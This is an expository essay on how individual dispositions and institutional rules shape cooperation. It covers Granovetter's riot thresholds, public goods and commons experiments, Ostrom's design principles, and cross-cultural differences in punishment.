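The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The threshold reflects character and circumstances. Someone who would enjoy a riot or doesn't fear arrest has a low threshold, and the arrival of the police may raise everyone's.

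In the first crowd, one person has a threshold of 0, another has a threshold of 1, another 2, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins. The person with threshold 2 then sees two rioters and joins, and this continues until all 100 people are rioting.

If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the same person as before breaks the window. But everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters, so the riot ends with one.

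The general rule is that if *r* people are rioting, the number rioting at the next step is the number of people whose threshold is *r* or lower:

next *r* = *F*(*r*)

The riot stops growing when *F*(*r*) = *r*. In the first crowd, *F*(1) is 2, so the riot grows, but in the second, *F*(1) is 1, so it stops. Macy and Evtushenko added a third crowd in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (2020), in which everyone is eager but nobody will go first.

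| Thresholds in the crowd | Average threshold | Number who riot |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 … 99 | 49.5 | 100 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3 … 99 | 49.51 | 1 |
| 1 for everyone | 1 | 0 |

Granovetter imagined newspapers describing the first crowd as radicals and the second as "solid citizens" watching a lone troublemaker. Both descriptions would be examples of the fallacy of division, since 99 of the 100 people are the same in both crowds. The third crowd might not make the news, though its members are by far the most willing to riot.

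Inferring what a crowd will do from its members is no more reliable. An investigator who interviewed everyone in the square and estimated each person's threshold to within one point still could not tell whether one person would riot or 100. The average threshold would mislead her even more, as the third crowd shows.

The even spread of thresholds is artificial, so Granovetter also tried a bell-shaped distribution with an average of 25. At most about six people rioted until the standard deviation of the thresholds, a measure of their spread, rose past about 12.2. The number then jumped to nearly 100. He could find no obvious sociological explanation for the jump.

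Chance can have a similar effect on whole cities. If a city's residents have thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 99, and crowds of 100 form at random, about 37 per cent of the crowds will contain nobody who would start a riot. Another 14 per cent will contain one such person but nobody with a threshold of 1. Roughly half the crowds will therefore produce at most one rioter, while others from the same population may produce many.

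Granovetter used this reasoning to reinterpret Seymour Spilerman's research on racial disorders in American cities between 1961 and 1968. Spilerman had found that the number of disorders in a city depended mainly on the size of its black population and little on local conditions. Granovetter suggested that larger populations have more incidents at which a crowd gathers. If each gathering has a 10 per cent chance of becoming a large riot, a town with one gathering has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding a large riot, while a city with ten has a 35 per cent chance, even if its residents are no more inclined to riot than the town's.

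Real crowds are probably less delicate than Granovetter's first example. His people follow their thresholds exactly, so someone with a threshold of 2 will never join a single rioter. Macy and Evtushenko let people make occasional mistakes, joining too early or holding back too long. In one version, with an average error rate of about 3 per cent, most of the unpredictability disappeared, because a person who joins a little early can bridge a gap in the thresholds. This makes a group's behaviour easier to predict from its members' wishes. But Macy and Evtushenko still agreed with Granovetter that a group can get stuck at a level of participation that does not match what its members want.

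### A few selfish or a few generous members

The members of a group also differ in how they respond to one another. In *The nature of human altruism* (2003), a review in the journal *Nature*, the economists Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher argued that, depending on the environment, a minority of altruists can make a selfish majority cooperate, or a few selfish people can lead many altruists to stop cooperating.

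Cooperation could unravel if three conditional cooperators were grouped with one player who never gives. In the first round, the three cooperators each give all 20 of their tokens. After that, each gives the average of what the other three players gave in the round before. They each give 13.3 tokens in the second round, 8.9 in the third, 5.9 in the fourth and fewer than 3 by the sixth, so someone who saw only the sixth round would take all four players for free-riders.

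Whether a generous minority can have the opposite effect may depend on who moves first. In the public goods game with two players instead of four, and the same tokens and multiplier, each player still earns 32 if both give everything and 20 if neither gives. If only one gives everything, the giver earns 16 and the other player earns 36.

When both choose at the same moment, a selfish player gives nothing. Now let one player choose first while the other watches. If the second player is a conditional cooperator, she will match whatever the first gives, and if she is selfish she will give nothing. Let *p* be the chance that she is a conditional cooperator. A selfish first player who gives everything can expect to earn:

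32*p* + 16(1 − *p*) = 16 + 16*p*

If *p* is above one quarter, this is more than the 20 he would earn by giving nothing. So if 30 per cent of people are conditional cooperators, and everyone knows it, every selfish person who moves first will give all his tokens. If the players moved at the same time, selfish people would give nothing, and conditional cooperators would have little reason to give, since seven in ten of their partners would be selfish. Selfish first movers would also give nothing if only 20 per cent of people were conditional cooperators.

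Changing the order of play can therefore lead a selfish majority to contribute, but only if there are enough conditional cooperators for them to respond to. An institutional designer who ignored dispositions could not predict when the change would work. Letting players punish free-riders is another way for a minority to influence the rest.

### Stuck in a pattern that nobody wants

A group can stay in a bad equilibrium even if nobody in it is selfish. Granovetter mentions the audience at a boring lecture, where people who would all like to leave stay because too few others have left. He also discusses the sociologist David Matza's interviews with delinquent boys. Most did not think it was right to break the law, or even much want to, but none could admit this to the others without losing status, and each joined in when the others did. Someone who judged the boys by the number of cars they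 stole would have wrongly concluded that they were committed thieves.

The same thing can happen when people choose a website for buying and selling second-hand goods. Suppose that 1,001 people use an old site, and that its value to each of them is the number of other users, so 1,000. A new site is 10 per cent better for the same number of users. If *x* of the others have moved, a person gains by following them only if:

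1.1*x* > 1,000 − *x*

That requires at least 477 others to have moved already. In Granovetter's terms, everyone has a threshold of 477, and so nobody moves. Everyone would be better off if they all switched on the same day. Their staying put does not show that they like the old site or are too lazy to try the new one.

Academic publishing can work in the same way. Researchers send their best papers to a prestigious journal because hiring committees look for its name, and the committees do so because good researchers publish there. A critic looking for someone to blame may find that researchers and committees are responding sensibly to each other.

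In this kind of trap, nobody gains by going back once all the users have moved to the new site, so a well-publicised moving day might be enough. In the public goods game, by contrast, a player still gains by free-riding when everyone else contributes, so something must sustain an agreement after the first day.

People who blame systems can also be too quick to say that nobody wants the result. The owners of the old site benefit from the result, and some users may prefer it. Granovetter warned that thresholds alone do not show whether people are happy with the outcome. Matza had to interview the boys to learn that most of them were not happy with it.

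### The case for starting with individuals

Methodological individualists can accept all of this. They hold that explanations of social events should ultimately rest on what individual people do and why. A crowd cannot riot unless people in it do, and Granovetter calculated the size of each riot from individual thresholds, without assuming a group mind.

On this view, an arguer can repair the fallacy of composition by stating the missing premises. The full premises are that the members have certain dispositions, that they act under certain rules and respond to one another in certain ways, and that such people under such rules produce a certain outcome. If those premises are true, the conclusion follows. Hardin's argument about the pasture is sound in this form if the herdsmen want more income, anyone may add animals, and the herdsmen have no way of agreeing on limits. It becomes a fallacy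 when someone drops the last two conditions and concludes that herdsmen always ruin pastures.

Sometimes the premise about interaction is trivial. The sociologist Max Weber gave the example of people in a street putting up their umbrellas when it starts to rain. Each person responds to the rain, not to the others, so an observer can safely infer from a street full of umbrellas that most people there want to stay dry. An observer who knew that most people wanted to stay dry could also predict the umbrellas. Granovetter thought that even here a few people might wait to see what others did, but his model is of little interest when most people's choices don't depend on anyone else's.

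When choices do depend on other people's, the individualist needs a lot of information. Suppose a person will join a riot once half the crowd has joined. If 48 of 100 people are rioting, he stays out. But if he has 20 friends in the crowd, 15 of whom are rioting, and gives each friend's behaviour twice the weight of a stranger's, he counts 63 out of 120 as rioting, or 52.5 per cent, and joins in. When Granovetter and his colleagues added friendships to simulations of the first crowd, the most common result under most of the conditions they tried was a riot of one person instead of 100.

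Thresholds are also hard to measure before people act. David Dozier tested the model on the spread of family planning in 23 Korean villages between 1964 and 1973. He used 18 of the villages to learn how women's thresholds varied with their characteristics, then predicted what happened in the other five. The model did far better than standard methods that ignored thresholds when those characteristics explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, but worse when they explained less than half. The test somewhat favored the model, because some of the characteristics could not have been measured before the period began.

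Even complete knowledge of people's dispositions and the rules may not be enough to predict the outcome. The 1,001 users of the old website could all stay or all move, and either pattern would last. An individualist can fairly reply that the users' expectations are also facts about individuals, and that adding them to the premises makes the outcome predictable. But the users expect one another to stay mainly because they have all stayed so far. An equally sensible group might be using the better site simply because its members joined the internet a few years later.

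The people who live under a rule may not be the ones who chose it. This limits the individualist's further argument that, because people make the rules, an explanation by rules is really an explanation by the makers' choices. If the farmers at the canal inherited their rules from great-grandparents who had more water and fewer neighbours, the choices behind those rules would show something about the great-grandparents but very little about whether the present farmers would clear the canal under better rules.

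## What happens when the rules change and the people do not

The surest way to learn how the farmers at the canal would behave under better rules is to give them better rules and watch. Researchers can rarely do this in a village, so much of the evidence comes from laboratories. An experimenter can run a game for ten rounds, change one rule and run it again with the same players. If cooperation jumps, a difference in character cannot be the reason, since the players are the same. They might cooperate more because they have had practice, so careful experimenters also run the two versions in the opposite order.

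### Talk and fines in a shared resource

In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) tested Hobbes's remark about covenants and swords. They let some groups make agreements, let others fine one another, and let others do both.

Ostrom (2005), in *Understanding Institutional Diversity*, describes the game. Eight players each received 10 or 25 tokens a round. They could put a token in a safe market, where it earned 5 cents, or in a common pool that worked like a fishery, where each extra boat lowers everyone's catch. With *X* tokens in the pool, each of those tokens earned:

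23 − 0.25*X* cents

The group earns the most with 36 tokens in the pool, each earning 14 cents. But a player with an average number of tokens there who moves one more into the pool gains about 7.6 cents, while the other seven players together lose about 7.9. The equilibrium is 64 tokens, each earning 7 cents. At 72 tokens, the pool pays no more than the safe market.

When players could not talk, those with 10 tokens each captured 37 per cent of the maximum possible gain from the pool, which is close to the equilibrium. Those with 25 tokens each captured −3 per cent, so they would have done slightly better by not using the pool at all.

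After ten rounds, the experimenters let some groups sit in a circle and talk before each further round. The players then chose in private at their terminals, and nobody enforced their promises. Groups with 10 tokens each now captured nearly 100 per cent, and players broke their agreements in only 19 of 368 decisions. Players with 25 tokens each could cheat by larger amounts. They broke 13 per cent of their agreements, and their groups captured 62 per cent. Players saw only the total in the pool, so they could not tell who had cheated and had to scold the whole group. Complaints such as "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon" often worked.

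| Rules, with 25 tokens each | Share of possible gain | Share left after the cost of fines |
|---|---|---|
| No talk, no fines | −3% | – |
| Fines only | 39% | No improvement |
| Talk before every round | 62% | – |
| One talk, then fines | 85% | 69% |
| Group designs its own fines | 93% | 90% |

Fines alone left players no better off. A player could pay between 5 and 20 cents to fine another player between 10 and 80 cents, and players did this so often that it used up everything they gained from better behaviour. A few players who had been fined retaliated against the most restrained players, whom they suspected of fining them.

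The last row of the table comes from experienced players who met to decide whether to have fines and how large to make them. Four of the six groups adopted fines. The two that declined captured 56 per cent, and they broke 42 per cent of their agreements. Comparing groups that adopted fines with groups that declined is weak evidence, because a group that can agree on fines may be better at agreeing on anything. Comparing a group's first ten rounds with its later ones avoids this problem.

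Talking helps less when some users are left out of the discussion. Pamela Schmitt, Kurtis Swope and James Walker (2000) let six of the eight players talk and excluded the other two. The eight players captured 6 per cent of the possible gain when the two outsiders could use the pool as they liked, and 80 per cent when the experimenters held each outsider to between 4 and 12 tokens. When the outsiders had no limits, the six insiders seldom reached an agreement and broke half of those they made, since they could blame the outsiders for a high total.

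Juan-Camilo Cardenas took the game to village schools in Colombia, where more than 200 people who used local forests decided how many months a year to spend gathering wood. On average they earned 58 per cent of the best possible income when they could not talk and 76 per cent when they could. In a related experiment, five groups could talk, while another five faced an outside rule that limited each villager to the ideal amount of gathering. In each round, each villager had a one in sixteen chance of being inspected, and faced a penalty if found over the limit. The groups under the rule took more from the forest than the groups that talked, although everyone would have gained if all had obeyed. Cardenas and his colleagues concluded that outside control had crowded out concern for the group. With so few groups and so little inspection, the result suggests that weakly enforced rules can backfire,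 but it is little evidence about the effect of strict enforcement.

### The same people with and without punishment

In the experiments on fines, players stayed together for an unknown number of rounds, so even a selfish player might have paid to fine someone in the hope of better behaviour later. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) removed most of that hope for 72 of their 112 students by assigning them to a new group at random every round. The other 40 stayed in the same group of four. All the students played the four-player public goods game described earlier, with punishment for ten rounds and without it for ten. Some played the punishment rounds first, and others played them second.

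In the version with punishment, players saw what each member had contributed and could then assign up to ten points to each of the others. Each point cut the target's earnings for the round by 10 per cent. Assigning one point cost the punisher 1 token, and assigning ten cost 30. Players knew which round was the last, and punishing in that round could not benefit a selfish player. If everyone were selfish, and everyone knew it, nobody would punish in that round or any earlier one, and nobody would contribute, whether or not punishment was allowed.

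| Average contribution, out of 20 tokens | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Same group, all ten rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Same group, final round | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| New group each round, all ten rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| New group each round, final round | 1.9 | 12.3 |

Contributions jumped as soon as the experimenters introduced punishment and dropped as soon as they withdrew it. In one group, all four members gave nothing in the last round without punishment, and the same four people gave everything ten rounds later.

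The change of rules also mattered more than the differences between groups. Each of the ten fixed groups contributed more on average with punishment than any of them did without it. The group averages ranged from 3.9 to 10.6 tokens without punishment and from 12.1 to 19.0 with it.

Fehr and Gächter labelled students free-riders if they gave nothing in more than five of the ten rounds without punishment. By that measure, 20 per cent of the students in fixed groups were free-riders, compared with 53 per cent of those whose groups kept changing. All the students were recruited for the same experiment, so the gap probably owes more to the changing groups than to character. When punishment was available, the students labelled free-riders gave 10 to 12 tokens more than before.

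In the first round, groups earned about 40 per cent less with punishment than without it. The fixed groups earned more with punishment from the fourth round on, and the changing groups only from the ninth. By the end, the fixed groups were earning roughly 20 per cent more with it and the changing groups roughly 10 per cent more. If the experimenters had stopped after three rounds, they might have concluded that punishment does more harm than good.

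In a further test, Fehr and Gächter made sure that no two players ever met twice, and players still paid to punish others in much the same way. Anger is a likelier motive than the hope of future gain. The researchers asked 33 other students how angry they would be at someone who gave 2 tokens when the rest had given between 14 and 18, and the median answer was 6 on a seven-point scale. The new rule let players punish, but it had an effect only because some of them were angry enough to do so at their own expense.

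### Letting players choose their rules

Unlike these students, players in an experiment by Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach (2006) could choose whether their game included punishment. The researchers divided 84 people into seven groups of 12, who played for 30 rounds. At the start of each round, every player joined either a public goods game without sanctions or one with them, in which a player could spend one token to take three from another player or to give them one. Only 37 per cent chose sanctions in the first round, and those who did earned less than the others. By the last round, 93 per cent were playing with sanctions and contributing nearly all their tokens.

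Some of the early difference came from who joined. The first people to choose sanctions were already giving about 13 tokens, against 7 in the other game. But most of the others later moved to the game with sanctions too, and 80 per cent of the players who moved gave more in their first round there than in the round before. Of those who moved, 27 per cent went straight from giving nothing to giving everything.

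Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories. Results in five of the laboratories met every criterion for success they had set in advance. The results in Oxford and Warsaw were weaker. Only 64 per cent of players in Oxford had chosen sanctions by the end, and players did not clearly earn more with sanctions in either city.

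This time, players did not avoid sanctions at the start. Between 53 and 69 per cent chose them in the first round, although those who did again earned less at first. In the well-known account, people first avoid punishment and then learn its benefits, but the second part is better supported than the first.

Punishment was also cheap, since each token spent on it destroyed three of the punished player's. Lo Iacono and colleagues called such values rather arbitrary and left open how expensive sanctions could become before players stopped using them. Behaviour also varied between cities under the same rules, with players who had sanctions giving an average of 10.7 tokens in the last round in Valencia and 19.8 in Zurich.

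### Fisheries, canals and alpine villages

A village that ruins its pasture faces lasting consequences that students who lose a few tokens do not. In the 1980s, Ostrom and her colleagues began studying real users of shared resources. They screened more than 500 case studies by anthropologists, historians, engineers and others for those that described who the users were, what they did, what state the resource was in and which rules people followed in practice. They recorded comparable details for 44 groups of fishers and 47 irrigation systems.

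Of the 44 fishing groups, 33 had informal rules about who could fish where. Of the 25 irrigation systems that farmers ran themselves, 18 (72 per cent) performed well. In her Nobel lecture, Ostrom gave the success rate of government-run systems as 40 per cent, but also as 7 out of 12, which is 58 per cent. With so few systems, the gap between 58 and 72 per cent could easily be due to chance.

Ostrom expected to find particular rules that went with success. She found 27 kinds of rule about who could use a resource and 112 about how, when and where they could use it, but none worked everywhere. She gave up that search and looked for broader features that long-lasting arrangements shared and failed ones lacked. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she set out eight, which she called design principles. The table follows the revised wording she later adopted.

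| Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | People know who may use the resource and where it ends |
| Fit | Rules suit local conditions, and people bear costs in proportion to their benefits |
| Participation | Most people affected by the rules can help to change them |
| Monitoring | Users, or people who answer to them, watch both the users and the resource |
| Graduated sanctions | Penalties start low and rise for repeat offenders |
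| Conflict resolution | Users can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and locally |
| Recognition | The government accepts the users' right to make their own rules |
| Nesting | Where a resource is part of a larger system, several layers of organisation share the work |

Villages in the Italian Alps met several of these conditions for centuries through contracts known as *Carte di Regola*. According to the economists Marco Casari and Charles Plott, the villagers agreed on limits to the use of a shared resource, how to watch for violations and what the fines would be, and the regional government approved the contract. Any villager could report a neighbour, but catching a violator took time and going to court took money, so the person who discovered the violation usually received a share of the fine.

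That share helped solve the problem of who would keep watch. Suppose a day on watch costs a villager 4 coins, and he keeps half of a 20-coin fine. Watching then pays whenever his chance of catching someone is above 40 per cent. Without the share, he would spend 4 coins to slightly improve a pasture that everybody uses. But watching stops paying once it has made violations rare. To keep them rare, the village would need some people who watch for other reasons, perhaps out of the kind of anger that Fehr and Gächter measured.

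Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás (2010) reviewed more than 100 studies of Ostrom's principles. By Ostrom's account, two thirds of the studies confirmed that lasting arrangements met most of the principles and that failed ones did not. The review led her to split three of the principles into more precise parts. *Exploring individual and organizational factors influencing cooperation in commons*, a 2025 review, also supported the principles and suggested why they work. Clear boundaries, for example, may strengthen users' sense of belonging to a group.

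This is respectable support, but the principles are loose enough that researchers can interpret them to match the outcome. A researcher who knows that a fishery collapsed may find it easy to decide that its rules did not fit local conditions.

### The objection from selection

A sceptic can accept all of these cases and still doubt that the rules caused the good outcomes. Trust among villagers may explain both their good rules and their healthy pasture. Commons that failed long ago may also have left few records, so the surviving ones could be those whose users were unusually lucky or well behaved. Ostrom's inclusion of failures helps with this second problem but does little to rule out trust as the explanation.

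Wai Fung Lam (1998) compared irrigation systems in Nepal, controlling for environmental differences. Systems run by farmers were in better repair, delivered more water to the far end of the canal and produced more food than those run by the government. A later database of 229 systems showed the same result. But Lam could not assign farmers to systems, so differences in how much the farmers trusted each other could still explain some of the result.

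Random assignment can deal with this because it makes trusting villages as likely to get the new rule as not. EGAP, a research network that coordinates field experiments on governance, funded six randomized trials of community monitoring, in which local people keep watch on a shared resource. The trials covered water and forests in Brazil, China, Costa Rica, Liberia, Peru and Uganda, according to Leaver and Lisiecki's *Round Up*.

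Slough, Rubenson and colleagues combined the results in *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts* (2021). The researchers had introduced monitoring to 400 communities, most of which took it up. People in these communities used less of the resource, were more satisfied with it and knew more about its management, all by modest amounts. EGAP's brief of the same title adds that monitoring helped even when charities or governments had started it. This is some evidence against the gloomier reading of the Colombian experiment, that rules from outside make people behave worse.

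*Understanding uptake of community groundwater monitoring in rural Brazil* reports that few of the 80 communities assigned to monitoring took it up, and that uptake was especially low where leaders or residents found it hard to coordinate. This is the second-order problem again, since a community that struggles to organise will also struggle to organise monitoring.

Low uptake makes an average effect look smaller than the effect on those who take part. If monitoring cut water use by 20 per cent wherever it was done, but only a quarter of the assigned communities did it, the average fall would be 5 per cent. But most communities across the six countries did take part, so low uptake can explain only some of why the average effect was modest. The trials also tested only one of the eight principles. A monitor who reports that the forest is shrinking gives people information, while the students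 in the laboratory could immediately take money from a free-rider.

The sceptic is therefore partly right. Monitoring improves outcomes when it is randomly assigned, so the benefits in Ostrom's cases are unlikely to be entirely due to selection. But the trials do not support the idea that one new rule will turn a failing commons into one of her success stories.

### Which claims about human nature survive

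Rules can produce cooperation without changing human nature. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, the same four people went from giving nothing to giving everything when the rules changed.

The evidence better supports the more careful claim that cooperation fails where no rules support it. By the final round without punishment, 53 per cent of the students in fixed groups and 75 per cent of those in changing groups gave nothing. But Hobbes was wrong that agreements are worthless without enforcement. Groups with 10 tokens each captured nearly all of the possible gain by talking. His view fits better when people are more tempted to break the agreement, or when some users stay outside it. A defender of the more careful claim could fairly reply that a regular meeting is itself an institution, but the claim would then mean little more than that people need some means of cooperating in order to cooperate.

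The experiments strengthen the claim that dispositions limit which rules will work. Talking did not change what anyone earned from a token, and punishing a stranger cost the punisher money he would not get back. Letting players talk or punish worked because enough of them kept promises or were willing to pay to punish free-riders. Kant's intelligent devils, given ten rounds and the same option to punish, would have punished no one and contributed nothing. Societies also differ in how people use the power to punish.

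## What people and cultures bring to institutions

A rule that relies on people to punish one another depends on how many of them are willing to do it, which can be many in one group and hardly any in another. The strongest argument that human nature matters rests on such differences. If the same rule works for one group and fails for another, a reformer who looks only at rules will often choose badly.

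### Conditional cooperators

Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, asked 44 students in Zurich to fill in a table before playing the four-player public goods game. The students wrote down how much they would give for each average amount the other three players might give, from 0 to 20 tokens. Their answers could affect how much real money they earned. A die roll picked one player in each group, and the experimenters used that player's table to set his or her contribution after the other three had each chosen a single amount. The students played only once, so nobody could gain by building a reputation. A selfish player who understood the game would write 0 in all 21 boxes.

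Thirteen students (30 per cent) did so. Twenty-two (50 per cent) were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more. Another six roughly matched the others' contributions up to 10 tokens, then gave less as the others gave more. Three fitted none of these patterns. Later studies found a somewhat more cooperative mix. *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hausladen, Engel and Schubert, 2026) cites a pooled analysis in which 61 per cent of people were conditional cooperators and 19 per cent were free-riders.

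Free-riders reduce contributions over repeated rounds, but contributions among the conditional cooperators in Zurich would have fallen even without them. Only four of the 22 matched the others exactly, and most gave a little less. If four conditional cooperators each start at 10 tokens and then give 90 per cent of what the others gave on average in the previous round, each will be giving fewer than 4 by the tenth. Fischbacher and colleagues concluded that free-riding will be widespread among anonymous players even when most of them are conditional cooperators, and that how fast contributions fall depends on who is in the group.

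### The confusion dispute

All 44 students had answered ten questions about the game correctly, so the experimenters assumed they understood it. Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016) tested that assumption in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments* by having people play with computers. Computers don't benefit from money, so even a kind player has no reason to give them any. Yet ZME Science, quoting the paper, reported that 50 per cent of the players were conditional cooperators and 21 per cent free-riders, much as if they had been playing with people.

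That experiment had only 72 players. In *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference*, Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin (2022) had 845 people fill in the table twice, once for human partners and once for computers that chose at random.

| | With humans | With computers |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators | 76% | 69% |
| Free-riders | 10% | 17% |
| Average contribution, as a share of tokens | 34% | 30% |

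Only 7 per cent of players cooperated conditionally with humans and gave nothing to computers, as a fair-minded person who understood the game would. Burton-Chellew said in the University of Oxford's *Giving money* that the earlier results cast doubt on the idea that people divide into fundamentally different social types.

If many players are confused, they may give less over time because they learn that giving costs them money. Burton-Chellew and West, in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, tested this on 237 published games with 17,940 players. They reasoned that a player learns faster when her own choice accounts for more of the variation in what she earns. If a token in the pot returns *m* tokens to each of *n* players, her own share of that variation is:

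(1 − *m*) / ((1 − *m*) + *m*(*n* − 1))

In the four-player game, where *m* is 0.4, this is 0.6/1.8, or 33 per cent. With twelve players and the same *m*, it falls to 12 per cent, because the other players' choices hide the effect of her own. Contributions did fall faster in games where this share was larger. Burton-Chellew and West also looked at ten games in which each token given returned more than one token to the giver. Both selfish and generous players should have given everything in these games, but players started by giving only 66 per cent.

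Houser and Kurzban's *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments* (2002) attributed about half of all cooperation to confusion, and the whole decline in cooperation to players becoming less confused. *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game* (2012) disagrees. Its experiment gave players so little information that they had to learn by trial and error, and this simple learning could not produce the pattern of contributions that economists attribute to conditional cooperators.

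Guangrong Wang and colleagues (2024) reported an experiment in which players had to pass a quiz before playing. By their measure, no more than 4 per cent of players then misunderstood the game, and players gave more to humans than to computers. In *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) replied that 74 per cent of players in one of the two studies still got a different question wrong. It asked whether the contribution that earns a player most in a single round depends on what the others give, which it does not. In *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, Fosgaard and Wengström (2024) added that the experiment had no comparison group with the usual, shorter instructions. Wang and colleagues maintained in their *Reply to Strømland et al* that experimenters should minimise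 confusion instead of using it to explain cooperation.

Hausladen and colleagues wrote in 2026 that researchers had still not reached a consensus. They analysed 50,390 decisions by 2,938 players and found that 21 per cent were "Switchers", who kept changing between cooperating and defecting. Earlier studies had often labelled players who fitted no known type "confused" or "other". Because Switchers often return to cooperating, a group that punishes or abandons them after one defection may end cooperation that would have recovered.

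Confusion probably accounts for a good part of what the tables measure, so 61 per cent is likely to overstate the share of fair-minded people. It may be closer to the share of people who habitually match what others do. Burton-Chellew and his co-authors allow that people may have such a strong habit of cooperating that they do it even with a machine, but object that the same habit could then be misfiring when people play with strangers. That is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know whether players are kind, but it matters less to someone designing rules for a canal, because a farmer who digs out of habit when his neighbours dig is as useful as one who digs out of fairness.

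### Forests in Ethiopia

Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld (2010), in *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management*, compared 49 groups of forest users in Ethiopia. They ran experiments to measure conditional cooperation, asked people how much they monitored the forest, and measured the forest's condition. Groups with a larger share of conditional cooperators had better forests, which would not be expected if people's answers in the experiments reflected only confusion about the game. Monitoring, which takes time and effort, was a key way conditional cooperators enforced cooperation.

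This comparison cannot rule out that a healthy forest makes people more cooperative, or that something else improves both. In a later paper, *The interdependence of rules and cooperative values in commons management*, Rustagi found that forests were best in groups that had both formal rules and cooperative values, rather than only one of the two. In a version for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference, the benefit appeared among young broadleaf trees, which cattle eat, but not among conifers, which cattle avoid. Better soil or more rain should have helped the conifers too, so the pattern fits groups that kept their cattle out of the forest.

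### The same punishment in different cities

Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran a public goods game with 16 groups of comparable participants around the world, with and without the option to punish. In some places, players punished only low contributors, while in others they punished high contributors just as much, and in some of those this cancelled the benefit of punishment. *Understanding and Addressing Cultural Variation in Costly Antisocial Punishment* reports that students in Boston, Melbourne, Chengdu and Zurich quickly learned to cooperate, while in Muscat, Istanbul, Minsk and Athens a substantial proportion paid to punish people who had been more generous than they were.

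In *The Hard Problem of Cooperation*, Eriksson and Strimling (2012) used these data to calculate how much the average contribution rose in each country when players could punish. They compared this increase with an index of how corrupt business people and analysts thought the country was. The table shows eight of their 15 countries.

| Country | Corruption index (10 = least corrupt) | Change in average contribution with punishment |
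|---|---|---|
| Australia | 8.6 | +9.2 |
| United States | 7.2 | +8.7 |
| Switzerland | 9.0 | +6.9 |
| China | 3.5 | +5.9 |
| Russia | 2.5 | +2.0 |
| Turkey | 4.1 | +1.7 |
| Greece | 4.6 | −0.7 |
| Saudi Arabia | 3.4 | −0.7 |

Across all 15 countries, the correlation was 0.74. China is a clear exception because its players used punishment well even though its score was lower than Greece's.

A player who was punished in the last round may guess that a high contributor did it and punish generous players in revenge, as some players did in Ostrom's experiments on fines. He may also resent generous people for making him look stingy. Whatever the motive, an official who had seen punishment work in Boston and introduced it in Athens would have found that it worked less well there.

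Herrmann and colleagues linked the punishment of cooperators to weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule of law. Someone who grows up where courts are unreliable may learn to treat a fine from a stranger as an attack. The players brought different dispositions to the same rule, but those dispositions may have been shaped in part by other rules years before, so the results do not show that national characters are fixed.

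### How people came to make rules

Evolution may explain why people everywhere have rules, and why the rules differ so much. Charles Darwin suggested that a tribe with many loyal and courageous members would defeat other tribes, even though those members gained little advantage over others in their own tribe. In *The Drama of the Commons* (2002), Richerson, Boyd and Paciotti developed this idea into a theory of how people manage shared resources.

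Cooperation can spread even when free-riders do better than cooperators in every group. Suppose two villages each have 100 people. In the first, which prospers, each cooperator leaves an average of 1.5 successors (children or imitators) and each free-rider leaves 1.7. In the second, which does badly, cooperators average 0.6 and free-riders 0.8.

| | Cooperators | Free-riders | Cooperators' share |
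|---|---|---|---|
| First village, before | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| First village, after | 120 | 34 | 78% |
| Second village, before | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Second village, after | 12 | 64 | 16% |
| Both, before | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Both, after | 132 | 98 | 57% |

Cooperators become a smaller share of each village but a larger share of the two combined, because the village with more cooperators grows. This works only while the villages stay different. Marriage between villages soon makes them genetically alike, but their customs can stay distinct for much longer if newcomers adopt the local ones. Richerson and colleagues therefore rely mainly on competition between groups with different cultures, though they leave room for selfish motives.

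On this view, people who lived for many generations in groups with rules would have needed to learn those rules and to care when others broke them. A capacity for making and following rules would then be part of human nature, and explaining a well-run canal by its rules would also rely on a fact about people. Particular rules would still differ from place to place. Richerson and colleagues note that the variety of human institutions challenges any theory based on a universal human nature. They also expect new institutions to develop slowly, so a village whose river has just started to dry up may not develop the rules it needs in time.

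Some of their evidence comes from experiments in which strangers play a game once. Burton-Chellew and his co-authors warn against building theories of human evolution on such games. A theory that allows for both cooperative and selfish motives is also hard to refute, because almost any behaviour fits it.

### Who pays for enforcement?

A group that can make rules must still get someone to enforce them. In *The Provision of a Sanctioning System as a Public Good* (1986), the social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi pointed out that enforcement benefits everyone, including members who do not contribute to it, which creates the second-order problem.

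Getting people to pay for enforcement is not always as hard as getting them to contribute in the first place. Suppose the four players in the public goods game, who would otherwise give nothing, can hire an inspector who makes everyone give everything. Before the fee, each player then earns 32 tokens instead of 20, so the group gains 48. Suppose also that paying part of the fee buys the same share of that gain. If the inspector costs 40 tokens, each token spent produces 1.2 for the group and returns 0.3 to the payer, so no selfish player will pay. If the inspector costs 8 tokens, each token produces 6 and returns 1.5 to the payer, so a selfish player would pay the whole fee alone.

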